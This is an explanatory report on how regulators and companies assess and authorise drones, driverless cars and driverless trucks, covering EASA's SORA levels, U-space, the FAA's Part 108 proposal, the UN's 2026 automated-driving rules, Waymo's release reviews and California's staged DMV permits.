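The drone's design has its own requirements at each level. At levels I to III, the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. Level IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, the kind of approval that an airliner's design needs. If the designer of the parcel drone has issued only a statement, the operator may be able to fly it over the farmland but cannot use it for the city flight at level V.

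The seventh objective, the closest to a dispatch check, requires the operator to check that the drone is configured correctly. The required robustness of this check is low at levels I and II, medium at III and IV, and high at V and VI. If a technician has fitted a heavier battery or a different parachute, the check should reveal it before take-off.

The operator submits all of this to the national authority as a "comprehensive safety portfolio", which is a form of safety case.

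### From a standing authorisation to a single flight

An operational authorisation covers a series of flights and can last for years. In Norway it lasts two years, according to *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), a notice to operators from Civil Aviation Authority Norway. An authorisation may name the locations, but EASA also allows one without named locations if the operator has adequate procedures for working out the flight area, buffers and surroundings at each site.

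In that case, the operator's own planners decide whether each new site fits the authorisation, so a mistake by them is a routing error. Suppose a planner uses an old map that shows 400 people per square kilometre, but a new housing estate has raised the density to 900. The parcel drone's ground risk class there is 5 instead of 4, so with no mitigations the flight needs level IV. The operator would fly it with an authorisation for level III.

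In some airspace, each flight also needs its own clearance. U-space is the EU's system of digital services for drone traffic, and member states can designate airspace where drones generally have to use it. Regulation (EU) 2021/664 sets out the procedure there:

1. Before each flight, the operator sends a request to a certified U-space service provider. It includes the drone's serial number, the category of the operation and the planned path in space and time.
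2. The provider checks that the request is complete, that the path does not conflict with another authorised drone flight, and that it respects any airspace restrictions.
3. If the provider accepts, it states how far the drone may deviate from the plan.
4. When the drone is ready, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorisation and may take off only after the provider confirms.
5. The provider keeps checking the authorisation against new restrictions and information about crewed aircraft, and it can change or withdraw the authorisation.

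Special operations, such as police and medical flights, take priority. Otherwise, the first request has priority. If two parcel companies want the same corridor at 14:00, the second to request it has to choose another time or path, even if it holds an authorisation for level V and the first needs only level III.

The clearance cannot replace the standing authorisation either, because it shows only that the planned path is free for those ten minutes, not that the parachute works or the crew is trained. The operator needs both, much as an airliner needs approval for a type of route and a release for each flight.

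### Part 108 in the United States

The FAA has proposed a different system, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. It missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule (Ryan (2026), *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had sent its text on 10 July to the White House office that reviews federal regulations, but the contents were not public (Harrison (2026), *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The known figures therefore come from the proposal of August 2025, and the final rule may differ. Until it takes effect, operators depend on individual waivers and exemptions.

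The proposal has two kinds of authorisation. An operator with a small fleet of light drones would apply for a permit, and one with riskier operations would need a certificate. The FAA would divide the country into five population categories, from almost empty land in Category 1 to the centres of major cities in Category 5. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the limits for permits, including these:

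| Type of work | Greatest weight, with load | Most drones in service | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb (25 kg) | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 110 lb (50 kg) | 50 | 2 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 lb (about 600 kg) | 10 | 1 |

An operator that wants to exceed a limit would generally need a certificate, though the FAA would not issue certificates for demonstrations. Even with a permit, the operator would need the FAA's approval for where it plans to fly, including the area's boundaries and the approximate number of flights a day. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* also rules out flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and crowded parks.

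Suppose the parcel drone weighs 10 kilograms with its load. Under Part 108, the company could fly it over the farmland with a permit but would need a certificate to fly it over the centre of a major city. Like SORA's risk tables, Part 108 takes location into account, but it also considers the size of the fleet. If the company put a 101st drone into service, it would need a certificate even to fly only over farmland.

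The additional evidence also differs. For a certificate, the company would need a safety management system, a training programme that the FAA accepts, and validation tests. The manufacturer would declare that the drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, but the drone would not need a traditional type certificate, which SORA requires for flights at level V. The American proposal therefore relies more on supervising the company, while SORA's higher levels also require regulators to approve the drone's design.

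The most disputed part of the proposal is the right of way. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The pilots' association AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whatever equipment they carry. This is reasonable because a pilot may not see a 1-metre drone in time to yield to it, and the drone's operator cannot check before take-off whether every aircraft nearby will be broadcasting. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the public consultation on this point.

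### Criticisms of SORA

SORA's classes are coarse. For the parcel drone in ARC-b with no mitigations, a density of 490 people per square kilometre leads to level III, where the designer's statement is enough. Densities of 510 and 4,900 both lead to level IV, where EASA has to verify the design. EASA lets operators who find the table too strict calculate the ground risk class themselves from the underlying mathematical model, and provides an online tool for working out the area a crash would affect. This helps operators near a boundary, but the result is still a whole number, so some jumps remain.

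The population data are a more serious weakness. Maps based on a census count people where they live, so an industrial estate can appear empty on a weekday morning. If 3 people live on a square kilometre where 2,000 work, the map gives the parcel drone a ground risk class of 2, while the daytime population would give 5. In ARC-b, this would raise the drone from level II to level IV. EASA lets authorities require maps that mark such areas and correct the figures, and it lets operators submit better data, such as satellite images or site inspections. But as with the trains' stored axle loads, only figures that are too high restrict operators, so authorities cannot rely on operators to correct those that are too low.

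The numerical targets also rest on assumptions that regulators are still testing. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the British version of the method, mentions work with JARUS on newer accident data and on validating the assumptions. The targets are per flight hour, so the number of deaths they allow grows with traffic. A fleet of 500 drones that each fly 2,000 hours a year could kill almost one person a year on average and still meet the target. Defenders can reply that the public accepts crewed aviation on the same basis. However, people under a delivery route may never order a parcel, so they may bear the risk without the benefit that people who choose to fly receive.

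Two assessors can also reach different results for the same flight. The air risk classes are qualitative, and an authority may raise the class if it thinks local traffic is heavier than usual. Where no suitable population map exists, an assessor may have to judge from a written description whether an area is "lightly populated" or "sparsely populated", which changes the ground risk class by one. National authorities may require different proof of robustness. EASA (2025) kept SORA 2.0 in force alongside version 2.5, and Norway accepted new applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026.

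EASA's main response is to advise operators to have the authority confirm the risk classes and the SAIL before they collect evidence. It also offers an automated platform for this first phase. Official maps of population and collision risk leave less room for judgement too. These measures should make the levels more consistent, but an assessor still has to decide whether a parachute test or a training record is good enough. If several authorities assessed the same application independently, comparing their decisions would show how much the outcome depends on the assessor.

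## Safety cases for driverless vehicles

The developer of a driverless car has to set out, in a safety case, its argument and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for particular roads and weather. A regulator, or the company's own management, then decides whether the argument is good enough for the vehicle to carry passengers. Driverless cars have no equivalent of EASA's tables, where a drone operator can look up how much evidence a flight needs.

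### A safety case for driving in rain

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to structure safety cases, begins with the single claim that the vehicle can operate in its operational design domain without posing an unreasonable risk. It supports this claim with two lines of argument. The first is statistical and covers the system's driving as a whole, using measures such as collisions per million kilometres. The second covers individual scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and must also justify confidence about scenarios that nobody has thought of yet.

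In this invented example, a company wants to run driverless cars in the rain in a city district with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. It claims that Model K cars with software release 7.2 pose no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in this district in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour.

| Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car can stop in time on a wet road. | From 50 km/h it stops within about 26 metres. In 600 track trials under artificial rain, it always detected the pedestrian from at least 40 metres away. |
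| The car stops driving before the rain gets too heavy. | Its rain sensor reads up to 2 millimetres an hour too low, so the car pulls over when the reading reaches 8. |
| Few dangerous situations remain undiscovered. | Test drives in rain turned up 30 new kinds of situation in the first 100,000 kilometres, but only one in the latest 100,000. |

A reviewer can challenge every row. Sprinklers on a test track may produce larger drops than real rain, and the car's lidar may react differently to them. If a system has no failures in n trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so after 600 trials without a miss, this car might still miss one pedestrian in 200. The company could run more trials, add another type of sensor, or lower the rainfall limit in its claim to 5 millimetres an hour.

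The statistical argument needs far more data. If the limit is one serious collision per 20 million kilometres, the company has to drive about 60 million kilometres in rain without a serious collision to show that it meets it. If 5 per cent of its driving is in rain, that means 1.2 billion kilometres altogether. The company cannot drive that far before it has permission to carry anyone, so it needs the evidence from scenarios as well.

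Once an authorised person has accepted the case, a dispatcher can use the claim as a checklist. A Model K with release 7.2 may go out in drizzle. If the forecast is for 14 millimetres of rain an hour, or the car received release 7.3 overnight, the claim does not cover the trip. The car stays in the depot until the rain eases or somebody has shown that the evidence also holds for the new release.

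### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, two sets of rules for automated driving systems. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that the draft global regulation does not set a single performance threshold.

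The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of organised procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that this system is subject to audit and must cover the driving system's whole life cycle.

The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Simulators have to meet credibility criteria, because one that overestimates the grip of wet tyres could make a dangerous car look safe. The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in spring 2026 that would let the assessor choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case. The tests can be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For the Model K, this might mean artificial rain of 5, 10 and 14 millimetres an hour. The test at 14 would show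 what happens if a dispatcher sends the car out in weather it is not authorised for.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires the safety case to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. UN News adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Guidance proposed by the engineering association SAE calls for a root-cause analysis if a car has a collision during testing. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

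After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, equip them with data recorders and report on their performance. The European Commission has studied measurements that might give a warning before anyone is hurt. In a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect (GlobalAutoRegs). The recordings are of human drivers, and an automated car may crash for different reasons.

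A vehicle that reaches the edge of its ODD can hand over to a person if somebody on board is ready to drive. Otherwise it has to fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so it depends entirely on this fallback. Stopping can also endanger people, for instance in a tunnel, so having the fallback does not justify sending a car into a storm.

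Some details of the fallback are still unsettled. In October 2026, a British paper listed open questions about how to define the mitigated risk condition and what the vehicle must do after reaching it. Another raised the question of how a vehicle should behave if expected remote support does not arrive. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a vehicle should start the fallback directly when a person has too little time to take over. The official guidance on both sets of rules was still under review in September (GlobalAutoRegs).

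### Legal force and starting dates

Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's approvals of vehicle types. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027. UN News expected this to take roughly a month, which conflicts with the six-month period in the notice. The regulation will not apply in a country that objects or gives notice that it does not intend to apply it from that date.

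The vote in June established the Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text. A member that cannot do so must explain why in writing.

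In January, China's representative told the UN working party reviewing the drafts that China's rules build on the global draft and add more detail. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs). The United States is moving more slowly. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and it plans to take comments until July 2027.

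Approval of a vehicle type does not authorise a company to run a taxi service in a particular city. The service may need separate permission, such as a state permit in California. The UN texts are vague about who must keep a vehicle within its permitted area, and a British review found that they use "area of operation" without defining it. The European Commission has proposed dividing the duties of manufacturers and operators more clearly. Until those duties are clearly divided, a manufacturer could write a limit on rain into its safety case while the operator's dispatch software sends vehicles out without checking the weather.

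### How Waymo approves a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo explain how the company decides whether a new version of its driving system may enter service. In each review, Waymo applies twelve criteria to one configuration, meaning specified hardware and software in a specific vehicle for a specific use, such as ride-hailing.

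| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the system copes when other road users create a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
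| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible result |
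| Risk management | Remaining gaps between how the system should behave and how it is likely to behave |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in daily service |

One of Waymo's benchmarks for collision avoidance is a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This is a demanding comparison, since real drivers may be drunk or looking at their phones.

Each criterion has its own targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before the evaluation begins. Waymo has no formula for combining the results. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine risks as different as a cyberattack and a misjudged turn into one figure, so senior staff weigh the twelve results together. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one poor indicator seldom decides the outcome, but a single event can block a release and has done so.

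Some of the evidence comes from tests of the new version and some from earlier versions already in service. The older data saves much test driving, but it is valid only if the new version behaves like the old one in the relevant situations. Someone has to judge whether it does for every update.

The decision on a release passes through three levels. The owner of each testing method writes and presents a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approved the targets beforehand, then makes the decision.

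The board decides whether and how a release enters service. It can exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, and set different mileage limits for different cities. For example, if rain is within the ODD in two cities but is less predictable in one, the board can allow fewer miles there. A dispatch system that enforced these limits would have to check the car's software version, the city, the weather, and how many of the permitted miles were left.

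The mileage cap, unlike the other limits, restricts the total harm the fleet can do while Waymo collects data from real service, in case the predicted collision rate is too low. It does not reduce the risk to a pedestrian who crosses in front of one of the cars. At one serious collision per 10 million miles, a fleet capped at 2 million miles would have 0.2 such collisions on average, and a fleet that drove 20 million miles would have two.

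### The company judges its own evidence

Waymo produces the evidence, sets the targets and decides whether the system has met them. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, so outsiders cannot repeat the assessment.

Waymo's safety case is partly a check on this process. In it, Waymo argues that the approval process, if staff follow it properly, will let only acceptably safe releases through, whereas the Model K's case is for one release. The team that writes Waymo's case is independent of the people who designed and run the process. The owners of the testing methods check that the team has described those methods correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. According to Favarò and colleagues, this separation makes it easier to find reasons the argument might fail and reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that supports what one already believes.

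The separation is useful, but these reviewers still work for the company, and one who had no part in the testing may know the planned launch date. Faults can also get through the process, as Waymo's software recalls show.

### When there is enough evidence

The industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready, according to *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's summary of its criteria. Interviews at other companies suggest the same. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop and test automated driving systems, each at a different company. They worked in China, Sweden, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, mostly for large firms.

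The interviewees choose tests to suit the function, since parking and motorway driving need different scenarios and criteria. They also combine several kinds of test. One pointed out that simulation may be enough for some behaviour but cannot expose hardware failures or delays. The interviewees use different criteria to decide when a stage of testing is complete. Song and colleagues conclude that important gaps remain, particularly in judging whether the evidence is comprehensive and convincing enough.

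Seven of the nine interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, and nine people are too few to show how common a problem is across the industry. The study is also about testing in general, which supplies only part of a safety case. But the interviewees had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, and their account matches what Waymo reports from much longer experience of driverless service.

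"End-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, may make the problem harder. Japan has asked the UN group to consider them, and warned in its paper that it is difficult to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour, or find the root cause of an accident. The first row of the Model K's safety case relies on measuring how far away the car detects a pedestrian. An end-to-end model may not report detections as a separate step, so the company might only be able to measure whether the car brakes in time. If it brakes late, testers may not be able to tell whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or misjudged the distance.

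### Pass marks and chosen conclusions

With a fixed pass mark, every manufacturer knows what it has to achieve, regulators can compare vehicles, and nobody can argue their way past a failed test. But the test covers only the situations its writers included, and a developer can tune the system to them. An airport shuttle at 20 kilometres an hour and a lorry on a motorway face different dangers, so a regulator may learn little about one from a test designed for the other. A safety case can deal with the dangers of the particular vehicle and the place where it operates.

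Several sides therefore support the UN approach. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir welcomes rules that do not depend on a particular technology or use. Khastgir is not neutral, since his department submitted proposals for the guidance.

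The main objection is that a company can write a safety case to reach the conclusion it wants. Suppose a company's cars have 0.3 collisions per million kilometres. Human drivers average 0.4 across the country, but only 0.25 on the streets and at the times of day when these cars operate. The cars therefore have 25 per cent fewer collisions than the national average, but 20 per cent more than people driving on the same streets at the same times. Both comparisons use accurate figures, and a company that sees the results first can choose the one that favours its cars.

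Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to make the comparison fair and sets its targets in advance. These are the right precautions, but outsiders cannot check either one while the targets are unpublished. A company could keep its targets private and still allow a check by giving them to the regulator before testing starts. The regulator could then see whether the targets later changed.

A regulator also needs a way to test what the manufacturer claims. The British review of Regulation No. 185 found that some requirements had no specific provisions for assessing them. Without a method to follow, an assessor is likely to rely more on the manufacturer's argument.

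Experience on the road will eventually expose some bad safety arguments. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls operational experience the true test of these systems and wants the rules to change as evidence accumulates. This is sensible, but the evidence comes only after the public has been exposed to the risk, so it cannot replace a sceptical review beforehand.

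A safety case can also look convincing because its writer left out an awkward hazard. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products first published in 2020, addresses this weakness by providing long lists of topics for the writer to consider. It requires a safety case but does not set a pass mark for the vehicle's driving or prescribe particular road tests. For the Model K, such a list might prompt the company to think about spray from lorries, puddles that hide lane markings, and pedestrians behind umbrellas, none of which appear in its three rows of evidence.

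UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators that show whether the claims still hold in service. The Model K's safety case assumes that the rain sensor never reads more than 2 millimetres an hour too low. If weather stations in the district show that the sensor sometimes reads 4 too low, a car that pulls over at a reading of 8 may still be driving in rain of almost 12. The company would then have to make the cars pull over at a reading of 6, or stop sending them out when the forecast is close to the limit.

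## California's staged permits for driverless cars and trucks

In California, a company must earn three permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can run a driverless service. The first lets it test with a safety driver at the wheel, the second with nobody in the driver's seat, and the third lets it deploy vehicles outside a test programme. On 28 April 2026 the DMV tightened these rules and opened them to heavy trucks, which it had previously barred.

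Few companies have reached the last stage. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver in June. Six had received permits for driverless testing, and three for driverless deployment. One company, Cruise, had since lost both of its driverless permits.

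### The miles and evidence for each stage

The required miles are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A heavy vehicle is one with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more.

| | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles a light vehicle needs first | none | 50,000 with a driver | 50,000 more without one |
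| Miles a heavy truck needs first | none | 500,000 with a driver | 500,000 more without one |
| How long the permit lasts | two years | two years | until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up |

The vehicles must cover these miles in autonomous mode, on public roads throughout the operational design domain. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per stage.

Truck developers may do part of their testing in other states. The regulations let a company count 400,000 out-of-state miles towards the first 500,000 and require 100,000 miles in California at each stage. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, puts the minimum in California at 200,000 of the full million miles, which would allow 800,000 elsewhere. This fits the regulations better than the figure in CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a trade report, which gives a limit of 400,000 out-of-state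 miles towards the full million.

Before its first test on a public road, the company must also test the vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended domain, show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and give the DMV a detailed description of its safety case. To remove the driver, it must also report the past year's collisions, system failures and hard braking, explain how the vehicle stops safely when something fails, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with a vehicle that has nobody on board. Before allowing deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

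Until 2026, companies testing vehicles reported disengagements, including those where a safety driver took over as a precaution. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only takeovers prompted by a failure of the driving system. Precautionary takeovers no longer make the figures look worse, but the company has to decide which takeovers were prompted by a failure.

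The mileage requirements are too low to show that a vehicle is safe. After 500,000 miles without a serious collision, a truck developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one per 167,000 miles.

The mileage minimums are also much harder for some companies to meet than others. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 60,000 a day. At that rate, its fleet covers the 50,000-mile minimum in less than a day. A start-up with ten trucks, each driving 500 miles a day, would need 100 days for each 500,000-mile stage. The minimums keep out companies with very little experience, but the DMV has to judge the others from their safety cases and test reports.

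### What a permit covers

For testing, a company must give the DMV each vehicle's identification number, licence plate and software version. A deployment permit covers makes and models instead. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, the company needs approval before it makes any of these changes:

- a different level of automation,
- a new type of road,
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the one on the permit,
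- a new geographic area,
- the removal of a restriction, such as a weather limit,
- a new make or model, or
- different days or hours of operation.

A company with a permit for 35 mph could raise its top speed to 50 mph without amending the permit, but would need an amendment to raise it to 55. An amendment requires an updated safety case and more testing, at least 25,000 miles for a light vehicle and 250,000 for a heavy truck.

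A new software release is not on the list. A dispatcher who checks only the permit will know that the model may drive in Sacramento at night, but not whether the safety evidence still applies to the software the car received yesterday. That depends on the company's own release process. However, the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys vehicles with undisclosed autonomous functions.

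The rules also require a company to certify that its deployed vehicles are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside their operational design domain. If a dispatcher sends a car to an address beyond the approved area, the car should be unable to drive there autonomously. This gives some protection against routing errors, provided the car's map shows the right boundary.

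### Why paying passengers need a second approval

A DMV permit does not replace any other permit that a service needs. The DMV decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, while the California Public Utilities Commission regulates companies that carry passengers for payment.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which the company sent to the Commission on 28 January, concerns a change that needed both approvals. On 21 November 2025 the DMV had enlarged Waymo's deployment area to include San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state, and had approved a new vehicle, the Ojai, for both the old and new areas. The approved domain covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours, and rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Waymo may limit some or all of its cars to a smaller area or milder weather, so its approved scope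 of operation can change from day to day without a new permit.

In the letter, Waymo asked the Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The plan explains how riders recognise their car, change the drop-off point and get out safely, and how support staff help them when a trip is interrupted. These matters are separate from how well the car drives, since a car could obey every traffic law and still leave a passenger stranded after a breakdown. The Commission requires a new plan when a company intends to change its service in a way that materially affects the existing plan.

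While the Commission was considering the letter, Waymo's position was roughly as follows.

| Trip | DMV approval | Commission approval | Could Waymo send the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar with a paying passenger, San Francisco | yes | yes | yes |
| Ojai with a paying passenger, San Francisco | yes | pending | no |
| Empty Ojai, San Diego | yes | not needed | yes |
| Jaguar with a paying passenger, San Diego | yes | pending | no |
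| Empty Jaguar, Sacramento, widespread ice on the road | no | not needed | no |

The two approvals can be weeks apart. The DMV approved an earlier expansion on 17 March 2025, and the Commission approved it on 1 May, 45 days later. Dispatch software that treated the DMV's date as the start of paid service would have sent cars out too early, even though they were technically ready and the DMV had authorised them to drive there.

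### Heavy trucks on slow local roads

Driverless heavy trucks may use only specified routes that are legal for their size, weight and load. They must stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as freight hubs, distribution centres, fuel stations and maintenance depots. The road must also be open to trucks of that weight.

The California DMV says it imposed the restriction because residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres are complex. An earlier draft required companies to submit every specific route. The DMV dropped this requirement after companies objected that the lists would be hard to maintain as their services grew. Companies must still give local authorities a list of the public roads they will use, but this list doesn't show which trips justify using a slow road.

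A truck travelling between two distribution centres may use a 25 mph street for the last half-mile if there is no more direct approach. If there is a traffic jam on the motorway, however, the truck should stay in it, even if a detour through a residential district would save ten minutes and the truck could drive there just as easily. The route planner therefore needs the purpose and endpoints of a trip to determine whether a road is allowed, and a wrong choice breaches the permit as well as producing a poor route.

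The company would have a weak argument that the shortcut is a direct route. The definition requires "the most efficient path of travel" between the two places, and the company could say the shortcut is more efficient because it is faster. But the definition also requires a generally linear or geographically logical path, and the DMV wants to keep trucks away from places like this.

When a road is closed and a truck has no driver on board, remote staff must follow the directions of police and traffic controllers. If the diversion conflicts with a height, length or weight limit, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it is legally allowed and physically able to take the diversion. Staff may not rely only on commercial map programs, because these do not show which roads are legal for a particular truck. Staff may use an alternate route to keep the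 truck moving for safety, but not for a commercial reason such as a late delivery.

Permission also depends on the load. The rules exclude oversize loads, bulk liquids that require a tank endorsement, hazardous materials that require a warning placard, and vehicles used by household movers. A truck that is allowed to carry boxed goods on a road therefore cannot carry a tank of milk on the same road.

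### Orders to leave an area

A fire or power cut can make an authorised trip dangerous. Under a 2024 state law, emergency officials can send a company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The California DMV's rules give the company two minutes after receiving the message to pass the instruction to its fleet. This requirement took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds.

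The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles in that time, so it might enter the area before the instruction reaches it. Cars already inside need more time to leave. Officials also have to set up the system beforehand, because once an official asks to start using the system, a company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information.

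The exclusion lasts as long as the official specifies, and the official can extend it. If nobody extends it, the area reopens, even if the fire is still burning. An expiring permission for a VDA 5050 release zone is safer, because the vehicle loses its permission unless the fleet manager extends it.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why officials wanted faster contact with the companies. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Companies must now answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. Heavy trucks need such a phone line too, but the two-minute rule doesn't cover them, so an official who wants them out of an area may have to ask by phone.

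### What happens when a company exceeds its permit

Under the testing rules, the DMV may suspend, revoke or restrict a driverless testing permit if vehicles drive outside the operating conditions in the company's application. It does not have to show that anyone was hurt or establish whether the dispatcher or the car made the mistake. It normally gives 15 days' notice, but it must act immediately if the testing poses an imminent hazard.

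Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the agency had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. It can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or the return of a safety driver. This should make the DMV more willing to act on minor violations, since it can restrict a service without shutting it down or needing the company's agreement.

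Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no specified penalty, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee considers it unclear what the DMV will do with these notices.

### The first truck permits and the Teamsters' suit

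In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak, two developers of driverless trucks, received the first permits to test heavy trucks in California (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). These permits put both companies at the first stage, because the rules require 500,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing.

A few days earlier, on 5 August, the state's branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed. Teamsters California (2026) argues that the DMV circumvented laws it had to follow, and presents the suit as a way to protect the public from dangerous trucks. The union also opposes the rules because it expects around 400,000 people to eventually lose their jobs as a result (Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Its announcement names the DMV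 as the defendant, while DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, writes that the union is suing several state agencies.

Supporters reply that the rules combine innovation with stronger oversight. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, told CCJ that the regulations demonstrate the state's "commitment to public safety". Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called them "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026). The R Street Institute's opinion piece *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union's approach obstructionist and points out that the union has adapted to new technology before.

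The permit process does not require the DMV to weigh lost jobs, so the union's economic objection would remain even if a truck met every safety requirement. That objection is a matter for legislators. They tried to address it with a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks off the state's roads, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 (Mishra, 2026). The union's legal claim is narrower and concerns whether the DMV followed the law when it made the rules. If the union wins, the trucks could lose their permits without any court finding that they are unsafe.

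The suit did not stop the DMV from issuing the first permits, and it was still pending in late August.

### Inspecting a truck before it leaves

A permit covers a company's vehicles for months or years, but a vehicle can develop a fault overnight, such as a leaking brake hose. A human truck driver checks the vehicle before setting off and may notice a problem while driving. A driverless truck needs someone else to check for faults.

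The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American enforcement agencies and trucking companies, designed an enhanced inspection for driverless trucks. Specially trained trucking company employees inspect the truck at its starting point before dispatch, and again at set intervals on long trips. The truck may leave only if they find no defects in the items they check. On the road, it can send enforcement officers an electronic message confirming that it passed the inspection, that its driving system is working and that it is within its operational design domain. The message is meant to let the truck bypass roadside inspection stations, but each state decides whether to allow this.

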